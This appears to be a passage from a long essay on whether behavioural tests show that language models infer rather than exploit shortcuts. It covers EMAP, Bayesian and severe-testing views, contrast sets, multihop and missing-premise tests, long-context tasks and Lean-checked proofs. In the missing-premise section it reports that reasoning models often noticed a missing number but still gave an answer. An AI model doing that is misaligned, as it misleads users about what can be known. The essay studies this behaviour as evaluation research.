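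A model can use two inputs by adding up what each contributes. Suppose it judges whether a social media post is cheerful. A smiling photo and a happy caption each earn one point, and a post needs two points to count as cheerful. If a post has both, changing either one will change the answer, so the model uses both. But the happy caption is worth one point whatever the photo shows. Hessel and Lee call such a model *additive*. In an *interactive* model, what one input contributes depends on the other.

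Entailment generally can't be additive. Take two premises, "The door is open" and "The door is closed," and use the same two sentences as hypotheses. A good model might score entailment like this:

| Premise | Hypothesis: open | Hypothesis: closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | −1 |
| Closed | −1 | 1 |

Adding a contribution from the premise to one from the hypothesis can't produce these scores. Let the two premises contribute a and b, and the two hypotheses c and d. The matching pairs must total 2, so (a + c) + (b + d) = 2, and the mismatched pairs must total −2, so (a + d) + (b + c) = −2. But both totals equal a + b + c + d, so they can't differ.

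Hessel and Lee check how much a trained model depends on interactions by removing them. Their method, called EMAP, runs the model on every possible pairing of the N premises and N hypotheses in a test set, including the mismatched ones. If f(p, h) is the model's score for a label, the new score for example i is

EMAP(pᵢ, hᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(pᵢ, hⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(pⱼ, hᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(pⱼ, hₖ).

The first term is the average score for this premise with every hypothesis, and the second is the average for this hypothesis with every premise. The third is the overall average, subtracted because the first two terms both include it. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign before this term, but the algorithm and the proof subtract it.) Hessel and Lee prove that the result is the closest additive approximation to the model, measured by squared error over all pairings.

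In the door example, every row, every column and the whole table average 0. The new score is therefore 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for all four pairs, so it no longer distinguishes them. EMAP doesn't change the scores from the rule for cheerful posts, because they were already sums.

Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on two datasets of questions about pictures, balanced so that a model should need both the question and the picture. The accuracy of LXMERT, a leading model of the time, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. They then tested the best interactive model they could find for each of seven tasks based on social media posts.

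| Task | Measure | Best model | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an Instagram post | AUC | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Relation of picture to caption, first scheme | AUC | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Relation of picture to caption, second scheme | AUC | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Relation of picture to text in a tweet | F1 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Which of two Reddit posts is more popular | Accuracy | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Sentiment of a tweet, first dataset | AUC | 75.5 | 75.9 |
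| Sentiment of a tweet, second dataset | Accuracy | 80.9 | 80.7 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, and guessing scores 50. Only one task loses a noticeable amount, 2.4 points. Two of the three tasks that ask how a picture relates to its text lose almost nothing, although they seem to require comparing the picture with the text.

The last row also shows that an interactive model can beat an additive one without gaining much from combining pictures with text. A simple additive model got 76.1% on that dataset, and the interactive one got 80.9%. The interactive model kept almost all of its 4.8-point lead after EMAP removed every interaction, so it must have been better at judging each input separately.

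Hessel and Lee allow that these tasks may sometimes require combining the inputs. The models may have needed more data to learn how, or better ways of representing each input. Additive models are generally poor at logic. Given three yes-or-no facts from each input, they could not exactly fit any of more than 5 million randomly generated logical functions.

For NLI, EMAP would make a more demanding necessary test than swapping premises. If a model lost nothing on pairs like those about the door, it could hardly be working out what follows from what. The code-word system would pass this test as well. Score each label 1 where the code calls for it and 0 elsewhere. Each label appears once in every row and column, so all the averages are 1/3, and the EMAP score is

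1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3

for every label and every pair. The system goes from perfect accuracy to pure guessing. By this measure it combines its inputs completely, and it has no idea what either sentence means.

A model can use the full input and still only match words. In the door example, the hypothesis follows exactly when it is identical to the premise, so a model that only compares words produces the same four scores as a model that uses the meanings of "open" and "closed".

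### Which relation does the model track?

A model's answers can depend on both texts even if the model isn't tracking entailment. The answers may instead depend on whether the texts have the same words, or on whether their code words share a cell in Feng and colleagues' table. On many ordinary examples, these relations agree with entailment. For instance, MNLI has 2,158 entailed pairs with complete word overlap.

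A small count shows how little dependence rules out. Take three premises and three hypotheses, and suppose that a model gives each of the nine pairs one of the three labels. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to do this. In 27 of them the answer ignores the premise, and in 27 it ignores the hypothesis. Three of these are the same, because they give every pair one label and ignore both. That leaves

19,683 − 27 − 27 + 3 = 19,632

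ways that depend on both texts, of which exactly one has all nine labels right. A stricter test might require that the answer to every hypothesis change for at least one of the premises. It would still let through 24³ = 13,824.

These numbers aren't probabilities, because training favors some ways of labeling over others. A model that has read a great deal of text is far more likely than a random choice to end up with the correct labels. But that reason to trust the model comes from how it was trained and what else it can do, not from the fact that its answers depend on both texts.

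## How much should passing a necessary test raise our confidence?

Passing a test of input use can be evidence that a model infers, but it isn't proof, because a model that uses both texts may only be matching words. The mathematician George Pólya explained the difference in *How to solve it* with Columbus's voyage. Sailors approaching land often see birds. Columbus's crew saw birds, so they were probably approaching land. Without the word "probably," Pólya wrote, this would be "an outright fallacy." Concluding that a model infers because it passed the test would be the same mistake. The crew saw birds many times without finding land, but Pólya thought that disregarding such signs altogether would be an even greater mistake.

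He gave the general pattern as follows:

- If A is true, then B is true.
- B is true.
- So A becomes more credible.

Pólya compared the conclusion to a force, which has a direction and a strength. We can infer from the first two lines that A becomes more credible, but not by how much, and he thought reasonable people could disagree about the amount.

Confirming B sometimes doesn't make A more credible. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a blog post by two psychologists, uses the example of trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam, which run every 15 minutes on Mondays. Learning that they are running every 15 minutes today doesn't make it more likely to be Monday if they run that often every day. How much B raises the credibility of A depends on how likely B would be if A were false. Columbus's crew knew that birds were less likely far from land, since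 Pólya mentions that they had seen them more often near the shore than on the open sea.

### Putting numbers on a pass

Imagine 100 models, of which 20 infer their answers and 80 do not. All 20 reasoners pass a test. If each of the other 80 has a 10% chance of passing, we would expect 8 of them to pass too, so 20 of the 28 models that pass would be reasoners, or 71%. If each has a 90% chance, we would expect 72 of them to pass, so 20 of the 92 would be reasoners, or 22%.

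Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers. Let p be the probability that a model infers, before anyone tests it, and let q be the chance that a model passes if it does not infer. A reasoner always passes, so the probability of inferring *and* passing is p. The probability of not inferring and passing anyway is q(1 − p). The probability that a model infers, given that it passed, is the first of these divided by their sum:

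P(infers | passes) = p / (p + q(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2, this gives:

| Chance that a non-reasoner passes (q) | Probability of inference after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 |

The value 0.2 is only an illustration, and people disagree widely about the right number for real models. They can still agree about how strong a test is, because a pass always multiplies the odds of inference by 1/q. With q = 0.1, odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4. But someone who starts at p = 0 will stay there whatever the model does.

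Two tests of the same claim can have very different values of q. Mazur (2012), in *Is it plausible?*, gives an example from the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. A mathematician could find a zero and check that it is on the line, which is a very demanding test. She could also pick random points off the line and check that they aren't zeros. But even if the hypothesis were false, she would have practically no chance of hitting a zero that way, so q is about 1 and she learns almost nothing.

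Mathematicians often have to judge claims they cannot yet prove. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, follows Pólya and argues that they update their beliefs in a broadly Bayesian way.

### When reasoners sometimes fail

If reasoners always pass, one failure brings the probability of inference down to zero, which is just *modus tollens*. But a reasoner can slip, or fall back on other knowledge, so suppose that it passes with probability r. Then

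P(infers | passes) = rp / (rp + q(1 − p)),

P(infers | fails) = (1 − r)p / ((1 − r)p + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and r = 0.9, a pass raises the probability of inference to 0.31 and a failure lowers it to 0.05. Failure is stronger evidence than a pass here, but it doesn't rule out inference.

If r and q are equal, neither a pass nor a fail changes the probability of inference. If q is higher than r, a pass slightly lowers it. This could happen with the random-premise test, which a word-matching model would pass almost every time. A model that does reason might sometimes keep answering "entailment" after the premise changed, and so fail, because it already treated the hypothesis as true.

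### Why a second test may add nothing

Suppose q is 0.5 and a model passes two tests. If a non-reasoner's chances on the two tests are independent, it passes both with probability 0.25. The probability of inference then rises from 0.20 to 0.33 after the first test and to 0.50 after the second. If the second test only repeats the first, every model that passed once will pass again, so the probability stays at 0.33.

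How much repeated testing helps depends on what "half of non-reasoners pass" means. Each non-reasoner might pass half the time by luck, and more tests would soon expose it. But if half of them use a method that always works on this kind of test, repetition won't help. Ten independent passes would raise the probability that a model infers to 0.996, but ten correct answers to similar edited captions don't justify that confidence, because a single method other than inference could produce them all.

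Pólya has a good example of why tests should differ. Pólya, in *Mathematical discovery*, imagines a class that wants to check Heron's formula for the area A of a triangle with sides a, b and c,

A² = s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c),

where s is half the perimeter. The students try it on an equilateral triangle, then on right and isosceles triangles, and finally on a "triangle" that has collapsed into a line. It works each time, and one student asks how many cases they must check to be sure.

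Checking more equilateral triangles would not have helped much. The formula A² = s × abc/8 is wrong, but it gives the right area for every equilateral triangle. It fails for a right triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, where it gives A² = 45 instead of 36.

Pólya draws a map on which each point stands for one shape of triangle. The equilateral triangle is a single corner, and the other cases the class checked cover the whole edge and a curve across the middle. Most of the map is unchecked, but he thinks the class can now reasonably expect the formula to hold everywhere. Similarly, a set of 300 edited captions is much better evidence if the edits would make many different shortcuts fail than if one shortcut could get every caption right.

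### Mayo's severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Deborah Mayo (2018) calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to produce data that agree with a claim, even if the claim is false. In lecture slides, Mayo (2024) also gives a stronger requirement. We have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is." That probability is the test's *severity*. If C can be false in only one way, the severity is 1 − q.

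One of her examples is a scandal at Duke University. More than 100 patients signed up for trials that promised to match their chemotherapy to their tumors, using a prediction model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins. A student later revealed that the check on the model had left out more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted it best. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data separate, the model predicted no better than chance. Almost any model would have passed the original check.

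Reporting only the best of several runs causes a milder form of the same problem. If a non-reasoning model has a 10% chance of passing on each run and researchers report the best of five independent runs, its chance of a reported pass rises to 41%. In the example with p = 0.2, the probability that a passing model is performing inference then falls from 0.71 to 0.38.

Pólya and Mayo largely agree. Pólya wrote that if a rule about all mammals holds even for the whale, the evidence is strong "just because the prospect of refutation was strong." But he also held that any verified consequence makes a conjecture more credible, while Mayo doesn't count a nearly guaranteed success as evidence. This disagreement makes little practical difference, since a pass with q = 0.99 raises the probability only from 0.200 to 0.202.

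They differ more in what they want to measure. Pólya asks how credible a claim has become, and Mayo asks how well somebody has tested it. She points out that physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they had tested this well, around 2012. The two can come apart in either direction:

| Probability before | q | Probability after a pass | Severity (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
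| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the claim is very probable, but this test adds almost no support for it. In the second, the claim has passed a severe test but is still probably false because it was so unlikely to begin with. The probability matters more for deciding whether to rely on a model, while severity is more useful for judging what an experiment has contributed and doesn't require choosing a value for p.

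In Pólya's pattern, a claim gains credit when something it implies turns out to be true. But Mayo (2024), in *Response to Ben Recht's post*, argues that ruling out chance gives good evidence only that an effect is real, not that a particular theory of it is true, even if the theory implies the effect. If a model's answers change with the premise far more often than chance would explain, its answers do depend on the premise, and inference is one possible explanation.

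### "No inference" covers many explanations

The hypothesis that the model does not infer covers every rival explanation, and these rivals have different chances of passing the test. The formula's single q should therefore be the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each rival is if the model does not infer.

Suppose there are only two rivals. A model that ignores the premise never passes the test, and a model that links certain words in the premise to certain words in the hypothesis passes 90% of the time. One researcher thinks that a non-reasoning model would most likely ignore the premise, and gives the two rivals weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Then

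q = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09,

and a pass raises the probability of inference from 0.20 to 0.74. Another researcher reverses the weights, which makes q = 0.81, and for her the same pass raises it only to 0.24. They have the same data and started with the same p. Repeating the test won't help much either. It would bring the first researcher only from 0.74 to 0.76, because the pass has already eliminated the rival that the test was good at catching.

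We also cannot assign weights to rival explanations that nobody has thought of, and Feng and colleagues doubted that a complete list of ways to cheat is possible. Suppose that these unknown rivals hold a quarter of the rivals' combined weight and would always pass. Then passing a test that every known rival fails would raise the probability that the model is reasoning only from 0.20 to 0.50.

For the same reason, confidence can fall without any new result from the model. Pólya noted that a person can keep believing both premises of his pattern and still learn something that makes A less plausible. If researchers thought that q was 0.1 and then revised it to 0.9 after discovering a shortcut, the probability of inference would drop from 0.71 to 0.22.

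Mayo (2004) partly avoids the problem by dealing with possible errors separately. On this account, a test gives a good indication that an error is absent if it didn't detect the error but very probably would have if the error were present. Researchers can therefore say which rival explanations an experiment would have exposed, without deciding how likely each one was. But this doesn't give them a probability that the model infers.

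### What context editing rules out

Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment from 2022 is a good case for this approach. Their RoBERTa model averaged 73% on SNLI examples whose premises one of them had rewritten to change the label. Here is how the main rivals compare with that result:

| Rival explanation | What it would do on the edited examples | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses only the hypothesis | Keep its old answers, which are now mostly wrong | Very unlikely |
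| It guesses | Score about 33% | Very unlikely |
| It remembers the test examples | Give the old labels, which are all wrong | Very unlikely |
| It learned quirks of the edits | Do well only after training on edited examples | Very unlikely |
| It adds up clues from separate words and phrases | Probably score poorly | Unlikely |
| It counts shared words | Do well only where the edits change the overlap | Doubtful |
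| It links words in the premise to words in the hypothesis | Possibly do well | Open |
| It infers some answers and uses shortcuts for others | Do well on some kinds of edit and badly on others | Open |

The evidence against the first four is strong. On 300 examples, 73% is about 15 standard errors above guessing, so picking the best of five runs can't explain it. The model also couldn't have learned from the edits, because Srikanth and Rudinger didn't retrain it.

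The fifth row is based on the bag-of-words model's score of 16%. The choice of examples lowered that score, but RoBERTa would have done just as badly if it had used the same method, so the result still shows that it didn't. But a bag-of-words model of this type essentially adds up a score for each word or short phrase, so it can't learn that "camera" points to a contradiction only when the hypothesis mentions crying. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether RoBERTa had learned such links.

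The published examples suggest that counting shared words would not be enough to pass. In one, the premise changes from a girl looking at a restaurant building to a girl enjoying food at her favorite restaurant. The label for the hypothesis that she "debates eating at a certain restaurant" then changes from neutral to contradiction. Both premises share "girl" and "restaurant" with the hypothesis, so a model that only counted shared words would have no basis for changing its answer. The same is true of an example in which a girl and her ox move from a green field to the Sahara. But a model could get that one right if it had learned to associate "Sahara" with "desert," without working out who is riding what.

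The last row of the table fits the results well, since the model did much worse on edits that turned neutral examples into entailments than on any other kind. Srikanth and Rudinger themselves accept that artifacts "can and do lead to models with exploitable heuristics."

By Mayo's standard, the claim that this model uses the premise has passed a severe test, because a model that ignored the premise would almost certainly have failed. The test was not a severe one for the claim that the model infers, since a model that had learned enough links between words might also have passed. How much the result should raise someone's confidence in inference depends on what they suspected beforehand. Someone who thought the model was ignoring its premises, as many did after the hypothesis-only results of 2018, has good reason to change their mind, but the result is much less informative for someone who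 already suspected word associations.

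## Do harder behavioural tests come closer to a sufficient condition?

Srikanth and Rudinger's model could have passed their test by linking words in the premise to words in the hypothesis. Other tests are designed to make such links useless, usually by requiring a model to do more with the text than respond to it.

### Connecting two facts

To work out which country became independent when the cold war started, a reader needs two facts: the cold war started in 1947, and India became independent in 1947. She can use the year in one to find the other. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show how a model can answer without connecting the two facts. The model looks for a sentence about the cold war and, separately, for one about a country becoming independent at some stated time. If the text has only one of each, the model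 correctly answers "India", and can even point to both facts, without comparing the years.

They call this *disconnected reasoning* and define it by what a model can do when it never sees all the facts together. Let C be everything in the text and F the facts that support the answer. Split F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, and run the model once on C without F₁ and once on C without F₂. The model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning if, for at least one such split, a trivial combination of its two outputs is correct. For answers, that means keeping whichever one the model gave with more confidence. For supporting facts, it means pooling the two lists, G₁ and G₂, and checking whether

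G₁ ∪ G₂ = F.

Without the cold-war fact, the model described above still answers "India." Without the India fact, it has no good candidate and should be less confident, which leaves "India" as the higher-confidence answer.

Trivedi and colleagues applied this to HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 questions. People wrote each question from two of the ten paragraphs that come with it. XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1, which here measures how well the words of its answers match the correct ones. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of those points, which left 17.5 for connecting facts. A much simpler network had about the same number left for connecting facts. On a stricter measure that also required finding the right paragraphs, XLNet beat that network by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts.

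The 17.5 is a rough estimate. As with hypothesis-only baselines, a model that can manage with half the evidence may still do something better when it has all of it. Trivedi and colleagues also note that their method is unfair to a model that already knows some of the facts. A model that learned in training when the cold war began could answer "India" without being given that date and still have compared the years. On the other hand, the method rules out only this type of cheating as an explanation for the remaining points.

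### Noticing that something is missing

A model that never connects the facts won't detect that one of them is missing. Without the cold-war fact, it may use a sentence about another war, which began in 1950, and still answer "India," although the years don't match.

Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a second test with three versions of each question. One lacks the first supporting fact, one lacks the second, and one lacks only an irrelevant fact, so the model can't identify the answerable version by its length. The model has to judge whether each version contains enough information and answer the one that does. A single wrong judgment scores zero for the whole question, so a model that always answers "enough" gets no credit.

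This makes cheating harder but not impossible. When they trained XLNet to score as high as it could using disconnected reasoning, it reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new test. A model can check separately for a sentence about the start of the cold war and a sentence about independence, and answer "enough" if it finds both. They write that a high score "suggests" that a model combines all the facts but doesn't guarantee that it does, and that the test can't show whether the combination is meaningful.

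Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, did something similar with math problems. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. A problem is missing a premise, Pᵢ, if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 but |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1.

In one of their problems, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, so he runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 meters a week. Without the length of a sprint, the problem no longer has a unique answer.

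They removed a number from each of 582 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and checked by hand that each had become unsolvable. They also made 300 easier cases by following the story from one problem with the question from another, such as a story about cookies with a question about pencils. The table shows the share of these problems in which a model pointed out the gap instead of giving an answer.

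| Model | Question from another problem | One number removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 99.0% | 54.5% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 93.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 10.1% |

The easier cases are like a random premise in NLI, because a model can spot the mismatch from the vocabulary. A model has to work out what the solution needs before it can notice that a number is missing. The second column is therefore the better test. All six models did far worse on it, though they solved over 90% of the complete problems.

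Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often noticed the gap early but carried on anyway, so the low scores don't show that the models missed it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the incomplete problems, compared with 1,226 on the complete ones. Models may have learned to produce an answer even when a problem has none, because almost every textbook math problem has one. Newer models still do this sometimes. For example, GPT-6 Astra pointed out the missing image in only about half of the laboratory questions described earlier.

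### Very long inputs

Giving the model far more text also makes a test harder. In the best-known version, "needle in a haystack," the model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long document. It can pass by finding that sentence and ignoring the rest. The 2024 benchmark NeedleBench added tasks with several hidden sentences, including one that requires tracing a family line through many statements. But *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) points out that retrieving several hidden sentences is just several independent searches, which is disconnected reasoning again.

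Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, designed tasks that need the whole input. They gave models lists of about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked for five in a row that were in alphabetical order. A model can stop when it finds them. If the task is to find the *longest* alphabetical run, it has to check everything. They also planted near misses, runs of five with one pair swapped. These are the results with the models' reasoning set to high:

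| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five in order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find five in order, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with the near misses placed near the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The last two rows contain the same kinds of near miss, so the models can evidently tell a sorted run from an almost sorted one. They have trouble with the search. The most common cause of failure was reaching the 16,000-token limit that Jain and Velingker set for each response. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 found the five strings 92% of the time instead of 62%. Its success rate fell to 10% when the list had 60,000 shorter strings, although the prompt was still the same length in tokens.

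Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence against inference. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* makes this point about oversized problems in general, and output limits are also central to the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper about puzzles. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a short computer program can get every answer right by going through the list and remembering the longest run so far. The program uses the full input, but it only compares neighboring strings and keeps count.

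Questions about real documents usually depend on very little of the text. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, collected 6,550 of them and measured three properties besides length. *Scope* is the share of the text that counts as evidence,

scope = tokens of evidence ÷ tokens in the document,

and its median was 0.66%. *Dispersion* is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. *Depth* is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. To decide which of two films came out first, a model can look up the two years independently and then compare them, so the depth is two.

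Of the three properties, depth is the closest to what people mean by reasoning, but its effect on scores was not the largest. Qin and colleagues estimated that, with the other properties held fixed, the average score of four models fell by 2.1 points from the lower to the upper quartile of scope, compared with 1.6 for depth, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.7 for length. They also used language models to label the depth of each question, and two such models agreed on only 65.6% of the questions. A model that answers a "deep" question may have used fewer steps than the label implies.

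### Sets of near-identical examples

Srikanth and Rudinger scored each edited example separately. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a stricter score in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts edit a test example in small ways that usually change the correct answer. A model is *consistent* on the resulting *contrast set* only if it gets every version right.

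In one example, the model must decide whether a sentence correctly describes a photo of two dogs face to face. The experts changed "dogs" to "cats," "two" to "three" and "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored," and in a fourth version they replaced the photo. The original is true and the four new versions are false. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, and a model that ignored the changes would always get at least one wrong because it would give the same answer to all five.

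They did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Four of the results were:

| Dataset | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 (sentences about pairs of photos) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| DROP (questions about numbers in a passage) | 79.9 F1 | 54.2 F1 | 39.0% |

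Some of the researchers took part of the test themselves, on examples they hadn't written. On film reviews they scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, so the edited examples weren't simply harder. The gap was larger on one of the four datasets they tried, at almost 7 points.

A shortcut fails on contrast sets if it relies on something the edit doesn't change. One of the models tested was a parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders," the last phrase belongs with "talks," but in "They demanded talks with great urgency," it belongs with "demanded." The parser got both members of such pairs right only 17.3% of the time, while random guessing between the two options would give 25%. Gardner and colleagues concluded that its choice depended mostly on the words before the phrase rather than on the phrase itself.

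Newer models can do very well on tests of this type. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) uses minimal pairs of posts in mixed Hindi and English to test whether a model can tell misogynistic posts from those that quote or criticize misogyny. Simple classifiers got at most 82% of the pairs entirely right, while a strong language model with a suitable prompt scored about as high as the test allows. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 97% on a translation task in which the context decides what a pronoun refers to, while an ordinary translation model scored just over 60%. These tasks are narrow, but they suggest that the 2020 results are a poor guide to current models.

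GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple released in 2024, applies a related idea to GSM8K by turning the problems into templates, so the names and numbers can change while the method of solution stays the same. Models of the time often scored lower on the new versions, and much lower when a problem also contained an irrelevant detail. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested something slightly different by changing the wording of questions instead of the numbers. Among the larger models, those with higher accuracy also gave more consistent answers to reworded questions, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, since a weak model can be very consistent if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

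### Why the tests don't add up to a guarantee

Gardner and colleagues wrote that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", which means they can show that a model is wrong near a given example, but not that it is right everywhere nearby. The sentence about the dogs has 13 words. If each word had just ten possible replacements, changing one or two words would produce 7,930 new sentences. Many would be nonsense, but each contrast set for that dataset contains only about two edited examples.

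Combining different tests helps, since each can catch shortcuts that the others miss. Here is how four ways of answering the problem about James would do on two altered versions. The first version lengthens the sprints to 70 meters, and the second keeps them at 60 but adds that James is 20 years old.

| Method | Original | 70-meter sprints | Age added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the published answer | 540 | 540 (wrong) | 540 |
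| Multiply all the numbers | 540 | 630 | 10,800 (wrong) |
| Multiply all the numbers except ages | 540 | 630 | 540 |
| Work out the distance from the story | 540 | 630 | 540 |

Each altered version catches one bad method, but the third method passes both. A problem that requires addition would catch it, but somebody could then think of a fourth bad method that passes that problem too.

In general, let R be the set of all methods that involve no inference, and let Eᵢ be the ones that fail test i. Passing n tests is a sufficient condition for inference only if

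E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ = R,

meaning that every method in R fails at least one test. Nobody can check this without knowing what is in R, and training can produce methods that no researcher has thought of. HotpotQA is a good example. Its creators wanted questions that required two paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues then showed that models could get many of them right without connecting the two, and built a test to prevent this, which XLNet could still partly cheat on. HANS caught one shortcut that hypothesis-only baselines had missed, but a model trained on similar sentences then learned another.

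Adding tests also makes a model that does infer more likely to fail at least one. If such a model passes each of ten tests 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Passing every test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for inference, though passing several varied tests can make inference much more probable.

### Proofs that a computer can check

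These tests mainly score the answer, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. In logic and mathematics, a computer can also check the steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* describes a benchmark in which models write short proofs in a simple notation and a program looks for the first real error. On MATH 500, which scores only final answers, GPT-4.1 got 87.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91%. On one of the proof-writing tasks, they got 35% and 94%. The models also often wrote proofs containing a step that they correctly rejected when asked about it on its own.

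Those are exercises with known solutions. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains that research problems require a complete argument, and that it is hard to establish its correctness without expert review. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can do much of this checking. Somebody writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Scientific American wrote that Lean's certification of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, "all but guarantees its correctness."

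In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture says that waves can focus sharply, but so briefly that they are much less focused at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and depends on a newly constructed equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day.

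A system could not have produced this proof by exploiting patterns in a benchmark's answers. There was no earlier proof of the full conjecture to memorize, and guessing that the conjecture is true would not supply the steps. Luck is not a plausible explanation either. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and a system that only imitates the style of mathematics gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will write a flawless proof about once in 23,000 attempts. A real system can go back and repair its mistakes, perhaps with Lean's help, but Lean only rejects invalid steps. The system still has to find the few valid steps that lead to the theorem among the endless valid steps that don't.

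It is hard to see how a system could do this unless something in it kept track of what follows from what. For that system and that theorem, the proof comes much closer to a sufficient condition than any benchmark score. Even without a success rate, one such proof shows that the system can do this at least sometimes.

However, a certificate covers only the statement somebody wrote in Lean. In December, OpenAI published six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which is a separate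 and stronger result.

A proof of one theorem doesn't show that the same model can prove the next one. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which it had selected from about 4,000 that it gave the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Solving even a few hundred such problems is extraordinary, but the model produced no publishable result on about nine in ten of the 4,000.

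It shows even less about other models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October 6 results to an internal model that the public couldn't use. Henry Yuen, a researcher who had worked on one of the problems since before 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that GPT-5.5 had made little progress on it a month earlier. A model that proves theorems may also still rely on a shortcut when it reads a photo caption. A Lean proof has explicit premises, and a program rejects anything that doesn't follow from them, whereas much of the answer in NLI depends on what a typical reader would assume, and no program checks whether the model used the premise to reach it.

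The proofs also show little about how the model found them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, with condensed summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. Yuen recognized his own earlier paper as the starting point of the proof in his field, and thought specialists in neighboring fields probably knew the techniques the proof added. He still found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque."

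## Can evidence from inside the model settle what behaviour cannot?

OpenAI's summaries don't show how its model found its proofs, but researchers with access to a model's internals can examine its computation directly. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called internal states, and passes them through a series of layers. Researchers can record and change any of these numbers.

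### Three grades of evidence

Evidence about how a model reaches its answers comes in three grades:

- **Behaviour** is what the model answers. All the tests described so far are of this kind, even those that change the input.
- **Encoding** is what somebody can read off from the model's internal states. Researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that sees only an internal state and has to predict something about the input, such as whether it contains "not."
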